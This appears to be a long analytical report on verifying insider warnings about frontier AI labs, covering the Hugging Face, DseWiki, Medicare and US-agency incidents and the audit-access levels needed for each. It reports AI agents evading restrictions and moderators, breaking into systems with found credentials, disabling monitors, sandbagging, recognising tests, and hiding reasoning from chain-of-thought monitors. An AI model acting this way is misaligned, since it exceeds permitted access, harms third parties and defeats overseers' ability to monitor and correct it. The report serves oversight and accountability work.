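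Anthropic had taken a different position in California. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated 15 October, the day before the leak, it proposed letting the state's attorney general seek a court order against a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the order could stop the model's release, internal use or further development. OpenAI also wrote to Newsom but did not propose letting any government block a model. Anthropic's two positions are compatible if it wants states to have this power only until Congress acts. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its critics say the federal draft is not strong enough to justify the exchange.

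Anthropic's draft is one of several federal attempts to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes others, including a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the same three areas as Anthropic's draft, though Trahan's rewrite would spare stricter state laws. Until Congress passes such limits, SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act will take effect on schedule.

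### Claims that a subpoena can settle

A sceptic could argue that agencies need no special access to models, because subpoenas and testimony have long exposed corporate wrongdoing. That is right for many claims about what a company did. Test reports, managers' messages and a few hours with the people who wrote them could settle whether a company rushed its safety evaluations or hid an incident. In 2024, documents alone were enough to confirm what OpenAI's exit agreements said.

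A company's records still come from the company, but a message that an engineer sent before anyone expected an inquiry is much harder to fake than a statement that lawyers draft in response to one. Witnesses who testify under oath can be prosecuted for lying. Investigators can also question several witnesses separately and see whether their accounts match.

Subpoenas work less well for events inside a machine. Logs may record exactly what an agent did, but hundreds of agents can produce more text in two days than a team of lawyers can read in months. A state could hire specialists to read the logs, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. It would have to demand them before the company deletes them, and receive them without heavy redactions.

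Claims about what a model is like are harder to verify, though a subpoena can sometimes be enough. If the company's own researchers found that a model disables its monitors, their report and testimony would confirm the insider's account, and a regulator could act without examining the model. But if nobody at the company ran the right test, or if the model recognised the test and behaved well, the company's files would show no problem and witnesses could truthfully testify that they had found none. Only someone able to run new tests on the model could then discover the problem.

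## What reporters and affected third parties can confirm

Reporters can talk to a frontier developer's employees without its permission and publish within days, but they cannot subpoena the developer or demand the use of its models. People whose websites an AI agent has attacked or misused can check their own records. Much of what the public learned in September 2026 about OpenAI's agents came from reporters, independent researchers and the Australian government, not from an American regulator.

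### How a newsroom checks a claim

Careful newsrooms tend to rely on four checks. They ask how an insider knows something, then look for a second person who learned it separately. Two employees who heard the same rumour from one manager count as one source. They look for documents and test whether these are authentic, for example by asking another recipient for a copy or comparing the dates with known events. They ask the company for comment, which lets it correct mistakes and sometimes produces a confirmation. And they ask outside experts whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

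Reuters used all four in a story of 4 September 2026, reprinted in The Indian Express as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents were using it as a message board to share ways of cheating on tasks and evading OpenAI's restrictions. About half used names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Much of the activity was traced through server logs to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and the researchers saw that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

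Anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher", and many companies rent Azure servers, so the case depended on the clues pointing the same way. Two "people familiar with the matter" also told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. As the software developer Simon Willison explains in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the phrase means that Reuters has anonymous insiders whom its reporters and editors find credible. He also notes that the researchers published their data. Readers can therefore examine the edits themselves, but they have to trust Reuters's judgment of the insiders.

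Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed that and said it could not respond meaningfully to the research because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication. With an advance copy, OpenAI might have given a more useful answer, but it would also have had time to publish its own version first.

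Four anonymous people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. A spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison calls this denial "quite narrow". It does not address resistance from anyone outside the legal team, or the allegation that officials kept the incident quiet. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The allegation about the lawyers remains disputed, and only the company's internal messages could settle it.

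### Which claims reporting can settle

Reporters can most easily confirm events, especially those that left traces outside the company. They can also confirm many practices if they obtain a document, as they did with OpenAI's exit agreements, or find several employees who did the work. A related dispute followed in July 2024, when insiders said OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures, according to Transformer. Reporters can confirm what an agreement required by reading it, but not what managers intended by it.

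Practices that leave no documents are harder to confirm. In a letter to Sam Altman on 2 September 2026, Texas congressman Casar (2026) asked about reported cases in which someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. He wrote that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied them. To confirm such cases, a reporter would need accounts from several people who were present, and the company might have told very few people about them.

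Reporting is a poor way to check claims about a model's properties. The two dozen sources whom Mills of Axios cited in November establish that many employees worry about concealment in unreleased models, but not that the models conceal anything. The employees may all be relying on the same internal test, which a reporter cannot rerun. Often the best a newsroom can do is quote the company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations, the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The admission is useful because it runs against OpenAI's interest, but the reporter has not checked the measurement.

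The same difficulty limits what outsiders can say about events. The DseWiki researchers knew what the agents had written to each other but not how they had reasoned before writing it. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* quotes the researchers as saying that this reasoning would probably reveal far more about what the agents were trying to do and why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats reasoning traces like these, along with details of the tools an agent used, as important evidence of what caused an incident, and recommends that developers keep them and give them to investigators on request.

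Reporters can confirm that an insider held the job and made the forecast, and they can find other informed people who agree or disagree with it, but they cannot confirm the forecast itself.

### The German website

DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the ten years before agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May 2026. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. After detecting that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". They stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst of activity on 1 and 2 July.

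The moderator was the first outsider to see the agents' work, but had no particular reason to connect it with OpenAI. The researchers made that connection in late August, after the attack on Hugging Face prompted them to search the public internet for traces of AI agents. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Outside investigators uncovered the case, Reuters published it, and insiders described what OpenAI had known, the one part of the case that the wiki could not show.

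It is still unclear when OpenAI learned of the incident. The researchers found that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that its staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. Common Dreams dates this apparent intervention to 21 June. Reuters' sources said only that officials had learned of the incident weeks before September. Both accounts could be right if engineers stopped the agents in June without telling anyone senior.

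A regulator may also have known before the public did. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. The date matters because the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and because a report that arrived after Reuters' story would only have confirmed what was already public. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the episode.

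Members of Congress had come close to finding the wiki. On 10 August, Casar asked OpenAI how many times its models had reached the internet without authorisation from training or test environments. In a footnote to its 31 August reply, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. The footnote may or may not have referred to the wiki, which the press reported on four days later.

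### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, US time (19 June in Australia), OpenAI had an internal agent researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice.

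The rest of the timeline comes mainly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November at a senator's request, and that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally while reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- On 10 September, Australian time, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read the message until the following afternoon.
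- On 15 September, the agency's testers confirmed the weakness that OpenAI had described, and the agency took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.
- On 24 September, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York.

OpenAI told the victim about the breach, and the victim's government made it public. No insider, reporter or outside investigator had found it. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports, however, that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had separately detected agents unsuccessfully targeting the Institute of Health and Welfare.

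OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Once it had the email, Services Australia could check much of it without OpenAI's help. Its testers could try the weakness themselves, and its security staff searched the agency's logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had left out. This is full verification because the evidence did not depend on OpenAI's word, but it could establish only what had happened on the agency's servers.

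The documents also show that the victim of a breach may not want it made public. On 18 September the agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He may have wanted time to secure the portal, which would be reasonable, but the agreement would have given both the company and the agency a veto over when Australians found out.

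### The US government websites

On 25 September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on the websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its sources were researchers at Transluce and a person familiar with the incidents, who may or may not have been an OpenAI insider.

OpenAI confirmed two of the three incidents. Its agents had used login credentials they found online to read public data from the Commerce Department's Census Bureau, and had copied public SEC information to another website. The company said neither was a breach and that it had notified the agencies in recent weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. The agencies therefore knew before the public, which learned of the incidents through a reporter.

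Outside investigators at Transluce discovered that on 17 June AI agents had made more than 200,000 requests to one of the Education Department's websites while looking for school statistics, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. Transluce told the department on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), which cites the technology site BleepingComputer. The department reviewed its systems and found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

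Nobody has firmly established whose agents these were. Transluce first said they appeared to come from OpenAI, which was still investigating. Within a week, Transluce said it did "not confidently attribute" the attempt to OpenAI, though the tactics were consistent with the company's earlier activity. The agents seemed to be answering a question from a Google benchmark, a standard set of test problems that other developers could also have used. The fuller report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), draws on a Portuguese web archive and a public record of scanned web addresses, which preserved the agents' requests but not the identity of whoever was running them.

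Some details also differ between news reports. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes agents finding access keys at the Education Department, while CNN, citing OpenAI, describes agents using credentials they had found at the Census Bureau. These may be two separate findings, or one of the accounts may name the wrong agency.

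| Case | Activity | When OpenAI knew | When the affected body knew | When the public knew | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From 24 May | Possibly by 21 June | Moderator saw edits on 2 June | 4 September | Outside investigators, then Reuters with help from insiders |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September | OpenAI told the victim; the prime minister told the public |
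| SEC and Census Bureau | Summer 2026 | Not published | Some weeks before 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI told the agencies; the New York Times told the public |
| Education Department | 17 June | Still investigating in late September | 25 September | 25 September | Outside investigators, then the New York Times |

### What an affected outsider adds

Outsiders can also expose an incident. Hugging Face announced the July attack on its systems before OpenAI did. A victim's logs can show when an intruder arrived and what it accessed, and the company under suspicion cannot edit them.

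But victims can confirm an incident only if they notice it. Hugging Face noticed, Services Australia did not, and the DseWiki moderator saw only spam. Smaller victims are probably less likely to notice. Volunteers who call themselves Swarmchasers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that much of this lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers can read what the agents posted, but for most of the sites they cannot tell which company was running the agents.

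A company can close that gap by telling the people it has affected. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Each could then compare OpenAI's account with its own logs, if it had kept them. Notification won't help outsiders check an incident that never left the company's network.

### Whether a warning needs checking before it has an effect

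Warnings have effects even when no one has verified them. Coxon's resignation post preceded a call by the heads of the leading developers for a slower pace, and helped him get a hearing before New York's councillors. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, explains this by arguing that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear losing staff who conclude that they work for "the bad guys". If so, public anger can change a company's behaviour even when no official has established the facts.

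OpenAI's decision in 2024 to drop its non-disparagement terms after press coverage is the best-known success of this kind, but it is a weaker example than it looks because reporters had the documents. Anthropic likewise promised to rewrite its draft federal bill after critics had read the leaked text and the company had confirmed it was genuine. In both cases, someone had already verified the facts behind the pressure.

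Coxon's warning is a better test, because nobody had verified its central claim. It is hard to say how much the warning achieved alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay on slowing down within days of Coxon's post, but he may well have begun it earlier. The attack on Hugging Face and the German wiki were also in the news. CyberScoop reports that Senator Josh Hawley used recent warnings of existential risk to bolster his inquiry into OpenAI, but the inquiry was about the Hugging Face attack. A 9 September letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) relied on press reports that the company had restricted the outside audit of that attack, and on the researchers' discovery of agents' posts. Both senators could point to confirmed events, and the warnings may have made them more willing to act.

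Public pressure also doesn't depend on whether a claim can be checked. Coxon's post drew its huge audience with a forecast that nobody can check. Casar's letter listed nine unanswered questions, including when OpenAI classified the models' danger level and who made the decision. Company records could answer that question quickly, but a post about it would attract little attention. An insider who wants to be heard therefore has some reason to lead with the most frightening claim, which is often the hardest to verify.

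A company under pressure can deny the claim. Koch and his co-authors point out that when OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, it repeated the accusation against them without publishing further evidence. Critics of the warnings can also express certainty they cannot support. Jensen Huang of Nvidia put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%, but neither he nor Coxon can prove his figure.

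Most importantly, outrage isn't evidence that a warning is true. Suppose insiders at two companies each claim that a new model disables its monitors, and only one of them is right. Both companies face the same headlines, issue similar denials and perhaps delay a release, but only delaying the faulty model protects the public. If the company with the faulty model has the better press office, it might release its model while the other company delays.

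The importance of checking a warning depends on what people are pressing for. Some measures are worth taking even if the warning is false, such as preserving logs, notifying victims quickly or opening an inquiry. After the criticism over Medicare, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Shutting down one company's model, however, does real harm if the warning is wrong. An outside body can therefore act well on a warning it can't check, unless the action would do serious harm if the warning were false.

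### How leak inquiries deter sources

Fear can reduce the chance of corroboration more than it reduces each person's willingness to talk, because corroboration requires at least two people. Suppose ten employees know of an incident, and each independently has a 20% chance of speaking to a reporter. The chance that at least two speak is about 62%. If a leak inquiry halves each employee's chance of speaking to 10%, the chance that at least two speak falls to about 26%. The reporter may still hear from one person, but a careful newsroom might not publish on one person's word.

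OpenAI's inquiry in September 2026, in which investigators asked staff to unlock their personal phones, could easily have frightened people with safety concerns, even if its aim was to protect legitimate company secrets. Some companies have also used legal threats. Koch told Transformer in 2025 that an AI company he did not name had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. Meta enforced an arbitration clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, that barred her from promoting her book about the company.

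To protect their remaining sources, newsrooms may describe a document without printing it, since its wording could show whose copy it was, or leave out the date of a meeting that only four people attended. An official who reads the story then has no document to examine or meeting date to cite in a subpoena.

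## Which kind of access would settle which claim

An official who follows up a warning can ask the company for a login to the model, the model itself, or access to the files about it and the people who worked on it. A login is the easiest for the company to provide, but it is the least useful for checking most insiders' claims.

### Black-box, white-box and record access

With black-box access, a tester can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Every customer of a public model has this access. It is enough to confirm that a model can do something and to count how often it does so in conditions the tester sets up. A company can greatly improve black-box access without giving access to the model's internals, by switching off the filters around the model, supplying the raw chain of thought or allowing many more runs.

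Black-box tests are bad at catching rare behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages its work once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. A company that gives the model a million tasks a week would have about 100 cases a week in its logs.

White-box access adds the model's weights and the calculations it makes on the way to an answer. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. A tester can save those numbers from cases where the model lied and cases where it told the truth, train a small classifier to tell them apart, and check whether the classifier detects a lie when the output looks innocent. The tester can also change the numbers and see how the model's behaviour changes, which is impossible for someone who can only send prompts and read replies.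 In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* says that attempts to read models' internals have so far produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising what models do. The weights also don't record who decided to skip a test.

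Record access means reading the training data, logs, test results, and internal documents and decisions, and interviewing staff. It shows what the company did and knew. But it misses anything that nobody wrote down or remembers, and any property of the model that the company didn't test for.

The argument that auditors need more than a login goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which divides up access in much the same way and calls access to the records "outside-the-box" access. The paper says that looking inside a model can establish why it behaves as it does, which gives greater confidence in a claim that it is safe. Apollo Research helped to write the paper and has an interest in this conclusion, since it does such work, but the argument has become stronger since 2024 because models have become much better at recognising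 tests.

### Why the public product may not test the claim

A customer who tries to check an insider's warning may be using a different checkpoint from the one the insider saw, and has no way to tell.

Safeguards can also hide a behaviour that the underlying model still has. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks to see whether it would attack targets outside its assigned task. Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by corrupting software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The Next Web reported that the institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so a customer repeating the experiment would probably have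 seen only a refusal.

The institute gave the model tasks and watched what it did, without needing to examine the weights. Its result suggests that black-box access can reveal a lot when the tester gets the right version of the model.

Many of the warnings in 2026 concerned models that customers could not use, or that their developers ran internally with fewer restrictions. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, for instance, ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so testing ChatGPT would not have shown how it behaved.

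Even if evaluators have the right version, the model may recognise that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reproduces an early case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 recognised a test and decided against misbehaving, though it did not seem to realise that anyone would read its reasoning. Hobbhahn reports that signs of such awareness rose from 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% for some experimental models. Experimental models aren't products, so the second figure is better evidence of the direction of change than of what customers would encounter.

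A model that recognises a test can underperform on purpose (sandbagging) or behave better than it otherwise would. O’Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable and give outside evaluators standard, meaningful access. Apollo Research (2026) goes further, saying that evaluators now need white-box access. That would let a tester suppress the model's awareness of being tested and repeat the test, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described. This would help only if the tester had correctly identified which of the model's internal numbers represent that awareness, which is hard to confirm.

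### The least access for each kind of claim

Confirming a claim usually takes less access than ruling it out, so the table treats the two separately.

| Kind of claim | Least access that could confirm it | Least access that could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Event, such as an attack on a server | Logs, from the company or the victim | The company's complete logs, with some check that none are missing |
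| Property, such as a tendency to deceive testers | Black-box access to the same checkpoint, plus the raw chain of thought if the claim is about reasoning | White-box access and records of internal use, which may still not be enough |
| Practice, such as skipping a safety test | A genuine document, or several independent witnesses | Full record access, including interviews |
| Judgement or forecast | None, though access can confirm the facts it starts from | None, though access can refute the facts it starts from |

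To check a warning about an event or a practice, an investigator mostly needs records, which a company can hand over without sharing its model weights. So the argument that whistleblower protection needs audit access is too broad if it means that every warning can be checked only by examining the model's internals.

White-box access matters most when the claim is about a property of the model and the first tests find nothing. A detailed warning can make that access unnecessary, because an inspector who knows which checkpoint to test and what kind of task makes it lie may see it lie within an hour. Without those details, the inspector has to search for a behaviour that the model may be hiding.

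### Four levels of assurance

An audit that relies on the company's own account will not satisfy someone who suspects the company of lying. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for making such differences explicit. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can give:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors get limited non-public access to a particular system for a fixed period and rely heavily on information from the company. The paper recommends this as a baseline for all frontier AI.
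- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and makes them less dependent on the company's statements. They also look at risks across the whole company. The paper calls this a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still fewer assumptions for granted while covering all the relevant systems and processes. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
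- **AAL-4** involves continuous verification, and auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their findings. This isn't feasible yet either.

Before a model's release, outside testers may get no access, less than a week, or more than 20 working days. Longer access lets them design tests for that particular model and repeat any that go wrong. But even a long audit can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions end.

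The paper has more than 40 authors, including Casper, but its lead author works at the institute that campaigns for mandatory audits. Other experts might set the levels differently. The scale is still useful for assessing a company's denial. If an insider says managers falsified a test report and the company responds by citing an AAL-1 audit, the auditors may have relied on that same report.

The scale measures how much confidence a general finding of safety deserves. An investigator checking a specific allegation doesn't need to rule out every possible deception. If an insider says that one report is false, comparing the report with the raw results behind it may settle the matter, even though no one can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit.

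### Whether GPT-6 Astra's design makes its reasoning harder to monitor

The best test of what each kind of access adds is a dispute where the company has published a lot but outsiders still cannot settle the main question. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which preceded the leak inquiry at OpenAI, traced Astra's less visible reasoning to a technique called recurrent depth.

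A conventional language model passes text through perhaps a hundred layers and then writes a token, which is a word or part of a word. If a problem needs more steps than it has layers, the model has to write an intermediate result as text, called the chain of thought, and read it back in at the first layer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a model with recurrence can instead send the intermediate result directly to an earlier layer, as a list of thousands of numbers that nobody yet knows how to read.

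If a problem needs 100,000 steps, each depending on the one before, a 100-layer model has to write at least 1,000 tokens to solve it. If the model runs every layer twice before writing each token, 500 tokens are enough, and an overseer gets half as much text about the same number of steps.

Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Fortune, 2026) reports that some experts saw the technique as a dangerous step towards models with opaque reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on 2 September that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning the number of layers between input and output, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He conceded that monitoring the chain of thought was fragile and getting harder, but said the reasons were unrelated to changes in architecture. *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), from the Chinese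 news site 凤凰网, reproduces his statement in translation.

Pachocki's figure is compatible with recurrence, since a model with as many layers as GPT-4 that ran each of them twice would have exactly double the depth. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) notes that he did not deny an increase in depth. According to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, OpenAI also said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that the company had not intended this.

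#### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's own measurements support much of the concern. In March 2026 the company found that its models could barely control their chains of thought (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*). A model that can't control its written reasoning will find it hard to hide anything there.

Six months later Astra could do it well. OpenAI gave the model more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to alter its reasoning. When the chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. These figures come from Astra's system card, the document of test results that OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI calls the fall in monitorability "substantial" in the card, and *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes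 the card's explanation that the chain of thought contains less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior".

In one evaluation, Astra shortened its chain of thought because OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring it. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only commands to software tools. The model became even harder to monitor when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring.

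Other results on the card favour Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, the company found about half as many serious signs of misalignment in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging if the company judged the model by its actions. But if the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, Astra might have triggered fewer warnings because its chain of thought was shorter, even if it misbehaved just as often. To find out, an outsider would need to know how the monitor works and check a sample of the runs the monitor did not flag.

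On 10 November OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it controls what it does write. Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their pretraining had given them lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text more accurately. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

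Pachocki co-wrote the paper, and its finding about architecture is hard to reconcile with his September statement, though he may have meant that other causes mattered more. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October, is also an author, for work he did while at the company. OpenAI was willing to publish research he had contributed to on the subject of his warnings, whatever it thought of how he had communicated with outsiders.

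The study gives some reason for caution about the alarming figures, because models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitoring, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The magazine also reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to answer, so a company with millions of customers saves money by choosing the stronger model.

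OpenAI released more figures on 22 November. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a log perplexity on OpenAI's main test set of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI began to see groundbreaking results in mathematics after upgrading to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing models to get worse, and he proposed that developers agree on limits they won't pass until they can monitor models better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (December 2026) asked every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning. Outsiders can't calculate OpenAI's perplexity figures because they have neither its private test set nor the probabilities that the underlying models assign to each token.

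OpenAI reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and adds that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they saw both the reasoning and the actions.

#### What more access to Astra would reveal

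An outsider using the public product can measure how well Astra solves problems when it can't write out its reasoning. Understanding AI reports that in one independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%. This is good evidence that Astra can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down, but it doesn't establish how the model does so or whether that reasoning includes anything it would conceal.

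Testers could check OpenAI's measurements if they had the raw chain of thought. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the company's monitorability test data and its scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. But OpenAI has normally shown its customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so outsiders can have the test but lack the raw text it is meant to score. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading this text can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. Ryan Greenblatt said that the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought. Even with Astra, the UK institute found reasoning in which the model recognised the limits of its task before going beyond them.

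Testers with white-box access could search Astra's internal numbers for plans that don't appear in its text. They could also check whether any layers run more than once per token. Finding a hidden plan would be very important, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that none exists, because the methods for reading these numbers are immature.

The design records would show most directly whether Astra uses recurrent depth, though an engineer could probably find out from the source code in an afternoon. Finding out how much the design contributed to the decline would take more work. The cleanest way is to train two models on the same data, one with repeated layers and one without, and compare how well a monitor does on each. OpenAI may have run small versions of this experiment when choosing the design, in which case an inspector could read the results. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to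 run it or pay someone else to, because an outsider is unlikely to have the computing power.

Outsiders can therefore accept with some confidence the insiders' broader claim, that OpenAI's models are becoming harder to monitor, because the company's own measurements support it even though that is against the company's interest. The narrower claim about the cause remains unsettled. Understanding AI treats the repeated layers as a fact, but even in December draganover wrote only that Astra was "reportedly" built this way, relying on The Information. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown how much the design reduced monitorability, or that Astra uses its unwritten reasoning to deceive anyone.

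### Whether Huawei derived Pangu from Qwen

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model in mid-2025, so anyone with enough computing power could examine them. A research group called HonestAGI soon reported that they looked suspiciously like those of Qwen-2.5 14B, a model from Huawei's competitor Alibaba. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) reports that the main statistic was a correlation of 0.927, while comparisons of similar models usually do not exceed 0.7.

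For each layer of the two models, HonestAGI calculated how widely the weights in certain matrices were spread around their average, rather than comparing the models' weights one by one. This gave each model a profile from its first layer to its last, and the group calculated the correlation between the profiles. A correlation of 1 would mean that the spread rises and falls in perfect proportion across the layers of both models, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

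Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. It acknowledged referring to open-source code, which it called common practice. Open-source code would explain similar software but not similar weights, because two teams can run the same training code and get very different weights.

There are good reasons to doubt the statistic, though. Profiles can correlate strongly without a common origin if both follow the same trend. The heights of two unrelated children correlate almost perfectly over ten years because both are growing. If weights in many models become more spread out towards the later layers, unrelated models could get high scores for a similar reason. A model also has only a few dozen layers, so the comparison uses few data points. The supposed ceiling of 0.7 depends on which models HonestAGI chose. The obvious check is to calculate the score for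 many pairs of models that have the same number of layers and a similar design but certainly have separate origins. If none came near 0.927, the accusation would be much stronger.

An anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei then published a detailed account on GitHub. The author said a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken competitors' trained weights and presented the results as its own work, first with Qwen and later with a model from DeepSeek. According to the account, colleagues had tried to remove the traces of Qwen, partly by training the model on dirty data. If they did, the two models might once have been even more alike than HonestAGI found. But this allegation also makes the account harder to disprove, because a low correlation would have been consistent with it too.

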